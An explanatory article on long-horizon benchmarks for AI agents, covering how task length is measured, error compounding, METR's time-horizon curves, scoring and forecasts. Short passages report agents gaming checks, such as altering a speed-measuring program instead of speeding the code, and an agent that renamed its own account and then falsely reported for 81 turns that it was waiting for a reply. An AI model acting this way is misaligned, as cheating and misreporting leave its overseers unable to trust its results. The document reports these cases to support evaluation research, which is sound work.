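# Long-horizon benchmarks for AI agents: do failures rise gradually or change in kind as tasks get longer?

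## What makes a task long and what a structural shift would be

An AI agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Long-horizon benchmarks test agents on tasks that require many such steps or that would take a skilled person hours or days. Agents generally fail more often as tasks get longer, and researchers disagree about why. Longer tasks may simply leave more room for ordinary mistakes, or agents may start to fail in a different way once a task passes a certain length, which would be a structural shift. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "long" and "structural shift" to mean different things.

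### A coding agent at work

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's name in a single database field, and a coding agent has to split it into a given name and a family name wherever the shop's software uses it. This kind of change, called a migration, has four stages, each building on the one before. The agent must change the schema (the definition of the database's tables), then the storage code that reads and writes those tables, then the interface through which other programs request customer data, and last the web pages customers see.

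The model only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into action. It supplies the instructions and the list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output and ends the attempt when it reaches a limit. The agent might search for the old field, find it in fourteen files, edit the first, run the tests, read an error message and edit again. Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

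A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including everything the model read and wrote and every command and its result. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the attempt. For example, a trajectory can end with the words "migration complete" while the shop's web pages still request the old field.

At each step, the model can use only the text that fits into its context window, whose size is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). File contents, test logs and the model's own notes accumulate there, and a long attempt may exceed the limit. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the trajectory with a summary. In the experiments of *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, compaction starts when the input reaches an estimated 200,000 tokens, although the input capacity is 480,000.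 If the summary omits the names the agent gave to new database columns, the agent has to look them up again or guess.

Chen and colleagues treat horizon as a property of the task, context length as a property of the model and long-term memory as a property of the whole system. A large context window therefore does not make a task long, and a model with a small window can work through a long task if the harness summarises as it goes. Even a very large window does not guarantee long-term memory, since the model can still start every session with no memory of the last.

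### Measures of length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. If a contractor new to the code needs six hours for the shop's migration, it is a six-hour task, even if the agent finishes in forty minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also requires a task to be a coherent whole. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

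Other researchers measure a task's length in actions. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Their example is an order for wireless headphones under $200, which has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions, from search to checkout, no matter how many a particular agent takes. Finding that minimum for the migration would require an expert's solution or a formal description of the task.

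A task's length can also be measured by the number of stages that a test can check separately, or by the longest chain of stages in which each needs the one before. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference by comparing a hundred independent renames with a migration like the shop's. The renames make up a hundred checkable stages, but none depends on another, so the longest chain has a length of one. The migration has four stages, each dependent on the one before. The renames are therefore twenty-five times as long as the migration by number of stages, but only a quarter as long by depth of dependence. The number of commands matches neither measure, since one shell command can carry out all hundred renames while a single elusive bug can occupy an agent for dozens of turns. (A turn is one reply from the model, which may contain many commands, together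 with the output that comes back.) *SkillHorizon* measures length in tokens, sorting its tasks into five bands by a measured reference workload, from 64,000 to 1 million tokens.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, November 2026) examined six existing datasets of command-line tasks and made clearer how far these measures diverge in practice. It defined a task's depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent can choose its next commands only after reading the last output. To estimate depth, the researchers told the agent how many turns it had, stopped it at that limit, and looked for the smallest limit under which one of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, still passed. Of the 296 automatically generated tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could solve without a limit, 278 (94%) needed three turns or fewer. The makers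 of one dataset, TMax, had reported an average of 16.3 turns, but its median depth was one, meaning that for a typical task the agent could send every command at once without reading any output.

On 105 tasks from the two datasets that people had written or reviewed, Huang and colleagues found that other models had lower pass rates on deeper tasks, even after adjusting for the amount of work (a rank correlation of −0.31). After adjusting for depth, they detected no relation between pass rates and the number of turns a model took. Their estimate depends on the models and the harness, and it leaves out tasks that no model solved, which may well include the deepest.

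Dependent stages don't necessarily add to this depth. An agent that knew the shop's code by heart could script all four stages of the migration in one reply, but an unfamiliar error message halfway through would force it to stop and read.

Retries make a short task look long. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon an agent realises, and note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. A chart of success against the number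 of actions taken would count this attempt as a long task. Since attempts that go wrong often drag on, such a chart can show failure rising with length even when length doesn't cause the failures.

### Three claims about a structural shift

The claim that failures change in kind on long tasks may mean any of three things. To tell them apart, suppose the coding agent has a 2% chance of getting each file edit wrong, and one wrong edit fails the task. Success then falls with length only because more edits have to go right, which is called compounding. The agent completes 82% of ten-edit tasks and 67% of twenty-edit tasks.

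One claim is that success drops suddenly, meaning that it falls more steeply over a small increase in length than compounding predicts. Suppose every change that touches more than ten files happens to be in the oldest and worst-documented part of the shop's software, where the agent makes every kind of mistake five times as often. Success would fall from 82% at ten files to 31% at eleven. The earlier edits would not have made the later ones harder, since an agent starting fresh on any of those files would struggle just as much. The failed attempts would also contain the same mistakes in roughly the same proportions as before. Calling the decline gradual in this sense means that success falls about as fast as compounding predicts at every length.

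A different claim is that later steps become harder because of what the agent did or saw earlier in the same attempt, which Peng and colleagues call trajectory-induced degradation. Old test logs in the context window might distract the model, or a clumsy edit to the storage code might create problems that the agent has to work around in the next stage. Such degradation need not cause a sudden drop in success. If the chance of a wrong edit starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each edit, twenty edits succeed 55% of the time instead of 67%, and no single extra edit lowers the success rate by more than about two and a half points. The mistakes can be the same ones as before, only more frequent. "Gradual" here means that earlier steps don't make later ones harder, so the fourteenth file is no harder at the end of a long attempt than it would be for an agent that started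 there with the other thirteen already correct.

The claim may instead be about the failure mix, the shares of different kinds of failure among failed trajectories. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the request at the outset, on top of the constant 2% chance of getting each edit wrong. Misunderstandings then account for 72% of failures on a one-edit task but only 14% on a twenty-edit task, with wrong edits making up the rest. The main cause of failure changes even though both risks stay the same and success falls smoothly. Failures are gradual in this third sense if long attempts fail more often than short ones, but for the same reasons and in similar proportions.

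More than one of these claims can be true at once. A harness that ends every attempt after forty turns would produce a sudden drop in success and a new kind of failure at the same length, without making any edit harder. Wang, Bai and colleagues combine two of the claims in defining a "breaking point" as a region where success collapses and failures change from recoverable local errors to the derailment of the whole attempt. Evidence that success collapses does not establish that failures change in this way, or vice versa.

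Researchers hold three broad views about failures on long tasks. One is that agents fail more often on longer tasks because they have more chances to make ordinary errors. Another, defended by Wang, Bai and colleagues, is that agents fail differently on long tasks, where planning and memory errors come to dominate. The third is that success rates alone cannot show which of these views is right. Peng and colleagues want benchmarks to compare success on the whole task with the success predicted from its separate stages, a comparison they call the horizon residual.

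### Forecasts and unattended work

Forecasters have extrapolated the growth in time horizons to tasks far longer than those in the benchmarks. If failures come only from errors compounding across steps, halving the chance of error per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at the same success rate, and there is no particular task length at which the trend should stall. A sudden drop in success rate at a month of human work, for example, would stall the trend there, and tests on shorter tasks might not reveal it in advance. If the accumulated history of a task makes later steps harder, progress would also depend on better memory and better harnesses.

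The forecasts are already sensitive to assumptions about long tasks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that one influential model puts the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, depending on how quickly the growth of time horizons accelerates, and that there is little data on this acceleration. Some newer forecasts rely less on the time-horizon curve. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and their argument starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that benchmarks overstate what agents do on real work. At 80% success, the horizons that Naam derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as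 long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, a difference in the content of tasks that would matter even if they were equally long.

Anyone deciding how long to leave an agent alone faces the same question, and a 50% time horizon does not answer it. METR warns that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Whether to let such an agent run for another hour depends on how the extra hour affects its failures. Under plain compounding, the shop's manager could measure the error rate per edit and schedule reviews to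 match. If success drops suddenly at some task length, the manager needs to know that length and keep each assignment well below it. If a long history itself makes the agent worse, restarting it from a reviewed copy of the code helps even when the review finds nothing wrong. And if the mix of failures changes, the tests that catch mistakes in short assignments may miss the ones that ruin long ones, such as an instruction the agent stopped following hours ago.

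The timing of reviews matters as well. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. The error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom appeared was 67% of the run's length. A supervisor who looked only at the end of these runs would have found the problem very late. In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents make an early error and then repair it.

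## How long-task benchmarks are built and scored

The success rates behind these forecasts and decisions come from benchmarks, and how researchers build and score a benchmark affects how success appears to fall as tasks get longer. Some researchers collect tasks and time people on them. Others lengthen a task, reuse whole software projects, or imitate varied professional work.

### Building long tasks

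METR's suites are the best-known collections of tasks that people have been timed on. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for the first version. They took 97 from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research tasks take about eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, each a single step that takes 1 to 30 seconds, so that they could also measure models as weak as GPT-2. In one of these, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the conversion from example files. In an eight-hour task, it has to write code for graphics processors that makes a program for testing trades on past data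 run thirty times faster, without removing any of the program's features.

These tasks differ in much more than length. The password question requires no knowledge of graphics processors, so if an agent passes it and fails the eight-hour task, the extra hours may not be the reason. Kwa and colleagues also rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation or a limited resource. On HCAST tasks, each additional kind lowered success by roughly 8%, beyond what the task's length predicted. Success rates also jump at tasks that take humans about one minute, where the researchers' own single-step questions end and HCAST begins. This break could be mistaken for a structural shift, but the models answered the short questions from a simple prompt and worked on HCAST as agents with tools.

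Designers can reduce this problem by varying the length of one kind of task. HCAST does this on a small scale. In one family of tasks, the agent creates a crossword puzzle on a three-by-three or five-by-five grid. HORIZON, a benchmark by Wang, Bai and colleagues, deliberately extends tasks. In its example of ordering wireless headphones, a designer could require the agent to look up the warranty before checkout. ChainSWE joins existing tasks, linking 304 software issues into 100 chains. But lengthening a task may change more than its length. In a full five-by-five crossword, each word is harder to place because it has to fit five crossing words instead of three.

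Large software projects offer tasks that are long without padding. SWE-EVO, a benchmark from December 2025, uses the release notes and version histories of seven open-source Python projects. The agent starts from one version of a project and has to make the changes that lead to a later one, which affect 21 files on average. In NL2Repo-Bench, published the same month, the agent starts with an empty folder and a single requirements document, and has to design and write a complete, installable Python library. Such tasks resemble what programmers do over weeks, but they are few (SWE-EVO has 48) and every project has its own difficulties, so it is hard to find a short task that matches a long one in everything except length. SWE-Milestone addresses this by dividing projects into milestones that agents can also attempt separately.

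AgencyBench and Agents' Last Exam cover a broader range of professional or simulated work. AgencyBench's scenarios take about 90 tool calls and a million tokens each, and a second model plays the user and gives the agent feedback as it works. METR's newest suite also includes open-ended professional work. In one task, the agent designs a test of AI systems, and METR's researchers judge whether they could use it. This breadth makes the benchmarks more realistic, but AgencyBench's counts of tool calls and tokens measure how much agents use on a task, not how much the task requires.

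### From timed people to a time horizon

METR bases a task's length on how long it takes skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They work in the same environment as the agents, while METR records their screens and pays bonuses for success and speed. The 2025 paper used more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR sets the task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. A third person who gives up after six hours doesn't change the result. RE-Bench is an exception, because people had a fixed time to do as well as they could. METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, and an agent passes by matching the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

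METR says it chooses a harness by trying the model on a separate set of practice tasks, then starts six independent runs on every task in the test set (the 2025 paper used eight). A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. METR records each run as a pass or a failure, using a pass mark for tasks with a continuous score.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. The formula, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out in a slightly different form, is

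p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, since the odds of success are (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks ten times each. The tasks take people 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours, and the agent passes them eight, five and two times, so its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. A curve with a horizon (h) of two hours and a slope (β) of 1 goes through all three points, so the agent's 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Real results don't fit a curve this exactly, so METR's software finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives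 each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones.

Another agent might also pass the two-hour task half the time but have a slope of 0.5. It would then pass the 30-minute task 67% of the time and the eight-hour task 33% of the time. Its 50% horizon would still be two hours, but its 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a flat curve like this. METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, a little under three hours, but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes.

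A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still pass some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Much of the apparent increase in risk with length therefore comes from differences between tasks. As tasks get longer, a larger share of them may contain something the model can't do.

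The logistic curve also smooths over abrupt changes at particular task lengths. If an agent's success rate collapsed at six hours, METR's software would still fit a gradual decline, so the collapse would be visible only in the success rates behind the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily at other lengths. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

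Because a single curve is fitted to tasks of all lengths, results on very short tasks can also change the estimate for long ones. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the model's results had improved. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The steeper curve also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

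### The November 2026 suite

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January, had expanded METR's suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But no task took more than 30 hours, and METR came to regard any measured horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results on a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer and more open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. One of these was to design a test of AI systems. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed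 tests useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

The new suite extends the range of task lengths, but it makes the effect of length harder to separate from other differences between tasks. If an agent does well on a 20-hour programming task and badly on a judgment task, the cause could be the kind of work, the way METR scores it or the number of hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the suite has few judgment tasks and that most of its human times are estimates.

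### Scoring an attempt

The simplest scoring method is to check the final state of the environment, regardless of how the agent got there. For the shop's migration, a checker could add a test customer, open the web page and see whether the given name and family name appear in the right places. Coding benchmarks usually run hidden tests, small programs that the agent can't see during its attempt. SWE-EVO averages 874 tests per task, and an agent resolves a task only if the finished software passes the required tests.

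A checker can also give credit for part of the work. LHTB, a benchmark of long tasks, gives credit by subtask, so the shop's agent might get credit for the new database tables and the storage code even if the web pages still fail. SWE-EVO reports a measure of partial progress alongside its all-or-nothing result, and NL2Repo-Bench reports the share of tests that the agent's library passes. Partial and all-or-nothing scores can give very different impressions. In NL2Repo-Bench's December 2025 results, the best agents passed just under 40% of the tests on average but rarely produced a completely correct library.

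No program can check whether a report is persuasive or a web page is pleasant to use, so AgencyBench and some other benchmarks have a model judge such work against a rubric, or list of criteria. The model also makes errors. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though a detailed rubric leaves less to judgment than that task did. Fully automatic checks may be too generous. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' measured performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole rather than by algorithm.

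Repeated runs, which Microsoft's ThinkingBox also uses, show how consistent an agent is. Suppose GPT-5 passes a third of a set of tasks every time, fails a third every time, and has an even chance on the rest. In three runs per task, it would pass 62.5% of the tasks at least once and 37.5% all three times. If it had an even chance on every task, it would pass 87.5% at least once and 12.5% all three times. The average success rate is 50% in both cases. Chance errors produce mixed results on the same task, while a missing skill produces a failure every time, so a benchmark that reports only the average leaves out evidence about why agents fail.

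### How scoring changes the curve

All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit can produce different curves from the same runs. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing any stage correctly, however many stages the task has. In one set of tasks, the stages are independent, like a list of unrelated renames. In the other, each stage depends on the one before it, so the agent can't complete any stage after its first error.

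| Number of stages | Tasks completed in full | Average share of stages completed, independent | Average share of stages completed, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 59% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% | 40% |

Suppose an agent is equally good at every stage of a task. Under all-or-nothing scoring, compounding makes its score fall steeply as tasks get longer, and the decline is the same for independent tasks as for chained tasks, where one error blocks the rest of the task. With partial credit, the score on independent tasks stays flat, so a reader might conclude that length makes no difference. The score on chained tasks still falls, but less steeply than under all-or-nothing scoring. A falling partial score on chained tasks therefore doesn't show that later stages are harder.

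Another weakness of partial credit is that someone has to decide how many points each part gets. If half the points for the shop's migration were for finding the files that mention the old field, an agent could score 50% without changing any of them. Longer tasks often begin with easy preparation, and generous credit for it would make performance seem to decline less steeply as tasks get longer.

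Pass marks can make a steady decline in scores look like a sudden drop. Suppose an agent's average score is 90 points on one-hour tasks and 80, 70 and 60 points on two-, three- and four-hour tasks, and individual runs are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of five points. If the pass mark is 75, the agent passes 99.9% of one-hour tasks, 84% of two-hour tasks, 16% of three-hour tasks and 0.1% of four-hour tasks. The pass rate falls most between two and three hours, although the average score falls by ten points with each added hour. Kwa and colleagues note that their pass marks have a related effect on RE-Bench, where partial progress by the models of early 2025 usually counted as zero because it was below human level.

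### Faulty checkers, cheating and cut-off runs

A checker may reject correct work or accept wrong work. The risk is greater when a benchmark's makers reuse tests from an existing project, since those tests may require details that aren't in the instructions, such as the name of an internal function. One audit found disagreement with 1.4% of verdicts from purpose-written checkers and 32.4% of verdicts from reused tests.

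Checker errors matter for the dispute about long tasks because they can add up just as an agent's errors do. If the migration involved twenty edits, and a separate check on each wrongly rejected correct work 2% of the time, a flawless agent would pass only 67% of attempts. The shop's agent, with its 2% chance of getting each edit wrong, would have the same pass rate under a perfect checker. On a one-edit task, the faulty check would lower a flawless agent's pass rate only to 98%.

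Checkers can also make the opposite error and pass agents that cheat. For example, an agent might change the program that measures its code's speed instead of making the code faster. Suppose the checker accepts such a trick in 10% of the runs that would otherwise fail. The measured success rate would then rise from 95% to 95.5% on short tasks, but from 5% to 14.5% on long ones. Cheating can therefore hide a steep decline at the task lengths where researchers are looking for one. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating in its runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores.

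Flawed tasks are common enough to affect even a carefully built suite. For the January 2026 version of its suite, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or cheating was too easy. Together with 73 added tasks and new testing software, these changes raised the horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%.

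Limits on tokens, time or turns also distort scores, because cutting every run off at the same point can by itself produce a sudden drop. When all tasks have the same limit, the longest are affected most, and their failures reflect the limit more than the agent's ability. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. If a benchmark records unfinished runs only as failures, readers can't tell whether the agent was off track or nearly done.

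### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Most suites have only a few tasks at the long end, so each one has a large effect on the results. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of METR's public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects the influence of a few tasks. Estimates for higher reliability need even more tasks. In a January note for METR, Kwa says a 99% time horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in every length band.

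The human times are uncertain too, especially for the longest tasks. METR's January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

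ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a person who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Task times also depend on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Most of METR's times are for people new to the task, so a "ten-hour" task may take an hour for somebody who knows the code.

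Errors in the recorded human times can also make a sudden drop in success look gradual. Suppose an agent passes every task shorter than ten hours and fails every longer one. If the recorded times are often wrong by a factor of three, some nine-hour tasks will be recorded as taking 27 hours, and some twelve-hour tasks as taking four. Passes and failures would then overlap across a wide range of recorded times, and the agent's success rate would seem to decline smoothly. A smooth curve on tasks timed this way is therefore weak evidence against a sudden drop.

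## The view that ordinary errors add up

The simplest explanation for why agents fail long tasks is that they make mistakes at the same rate as on short tasks but have more chances to make them, and one mistake is enough to spoil the result. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of how language models handle multi-step problems such as multiplication, included a proof that if the errors at each step are independent, the chance of failure approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of steps grows. In the same year, the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the idea to text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates his argument with an example in which a model with a 1% chance of getting each token wrong would produce a correct 100-token answer only 37% of the time. Language models now write correct answers much longer than that, so a uniform 1% error rate per token can't be right, but the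 argument may still hold for the steps of a task.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. Two steps both go right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and all n with probability

success = p^n

To find the longest task the agent completes at some success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × log(p) = log(s), so

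n = log(s) / log(p)

The shop's coding agent gets 98% of its file edits right, so it can complete a task of 34 edits without an error about half the time. The table compares two agents that are more accurate.

| | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 10 steps | 90% | 99% |
| Success on 100 steps | 37% | 90% |
| Success on 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 37% |
| Longest task at 50% success | about 69 steps | about 693 steps |
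| Longest task at 80% success | about 22 steps | about 223 steps |
| Longest task at 99% success | 1 step | 10 steps |

These agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but one can manage tasks ten times as long as the other. When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the longest task an agent can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate, measured in steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length ten times as long. The same gain in accuracy also adds more steps when the agent is already accurate. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% length, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

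Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If accuracy per step rises from 98% to 99%, then to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, the length of task an agent can complete doubles each time. Each gain in accuracy is half the last, so a benchmark of short tasks would show smaller and smaller improvements while that length kept doubling.

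### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into steps that anyone can count. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring length in human working time, as METR does. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given that it hasn't failed yet, is always the same. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the success rate likewise has a half-life:

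success = (1/2)^(t/h)

where t is the task's length and h is the half-life, which is also the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling t doubles the exponent, which squares the success rate. An agent that completes 80% of tasks of one length will complete 64% of tasks twice as long and 41% of tasks four times as long. It makes no difference whether a person divides an hour's work into six parts or sixty, as long as every part has to succeed.

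Setting the formula equal to any other success rate s gives the horizon t at that rate, with t/h = log(s) / log(0.5). The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 0.15 times and the 99% horizon 0.014 times. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 19 minutes and 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds. If horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found, agents reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%.

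The half-life also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day is less likely to complete two days' work, even if it treats the work as two one-day tasks. On Ord's account, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To test the idea, Ord drew exponential curves over the logistic ones in METR's charts of how six agents' success fell with task length. The exponential fitted some agents better and others worse. Ord judged it about as good overall, even though it has only one adjustable number and the logistic curve has two. But Ord compared the curves only by eye and called the results "merely suggestive".

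Ord also compared the predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, 0.32, with METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. METR estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures from that month as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The estimate has moved from below the prediction to above it, so this agent's ratio is too uncertain to be strong evidence either way. Before the correction, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were much further from the prediction, with an 80% horizon less than a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

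Ord inferred from the rough fit that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, although Ord noted that mixing people of different ability in one chart would produce the same pattern. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard rate, after a new analysis suggested that agents' risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

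Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried the exponential curve on different data. Project Euler is a website of problems that combine mathematics and programming, and it publishes how quickly its fastest users solve each one. For each of 22 model set-ups, the researchers sorted up to 50 problems into six groups by human time and fitted a curve with a single adjustable number. The median fit was good, with an R² of 0.92 (1 is perfect), but R² was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 and only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. The half-lives ranged from 7 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro to just over four hours for GPT-5.4.

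These fits exclude any group in which a model solved nothing, and six points is a small sample. A bigger difficulty is that a Project Euler problem usually depends on one mathematical insight, after which little can go wrong. A long chain of risky steps is therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline, even though the curve has the shape such a chain would produce. Holmes and Schmitt also cite a result closer to the proposed mechanism. On MATH², a benchmark whose problems each combine several mathematical skills, models' solve rates were roughly the product of their rates on the separate skills.

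### Long tasks with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy and known in advance. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the researchers give the model a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers supply both the plan and the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps. It has no tools, so the task tests models rather than full agents.

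The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and had them answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones already had the knowledge the task required. The models were also nearly perfect when they had to do only one part of the task, either looking up numbers or adding pairs of them. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

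Reasoning made a larger difference than model size. In another test, the researchers gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, failed on lists of more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled lists of over 100 words. The table shows the results for four leading models of 2025, with the error rate per word that the compounding formula implies.

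| Model | Words added in one turn at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

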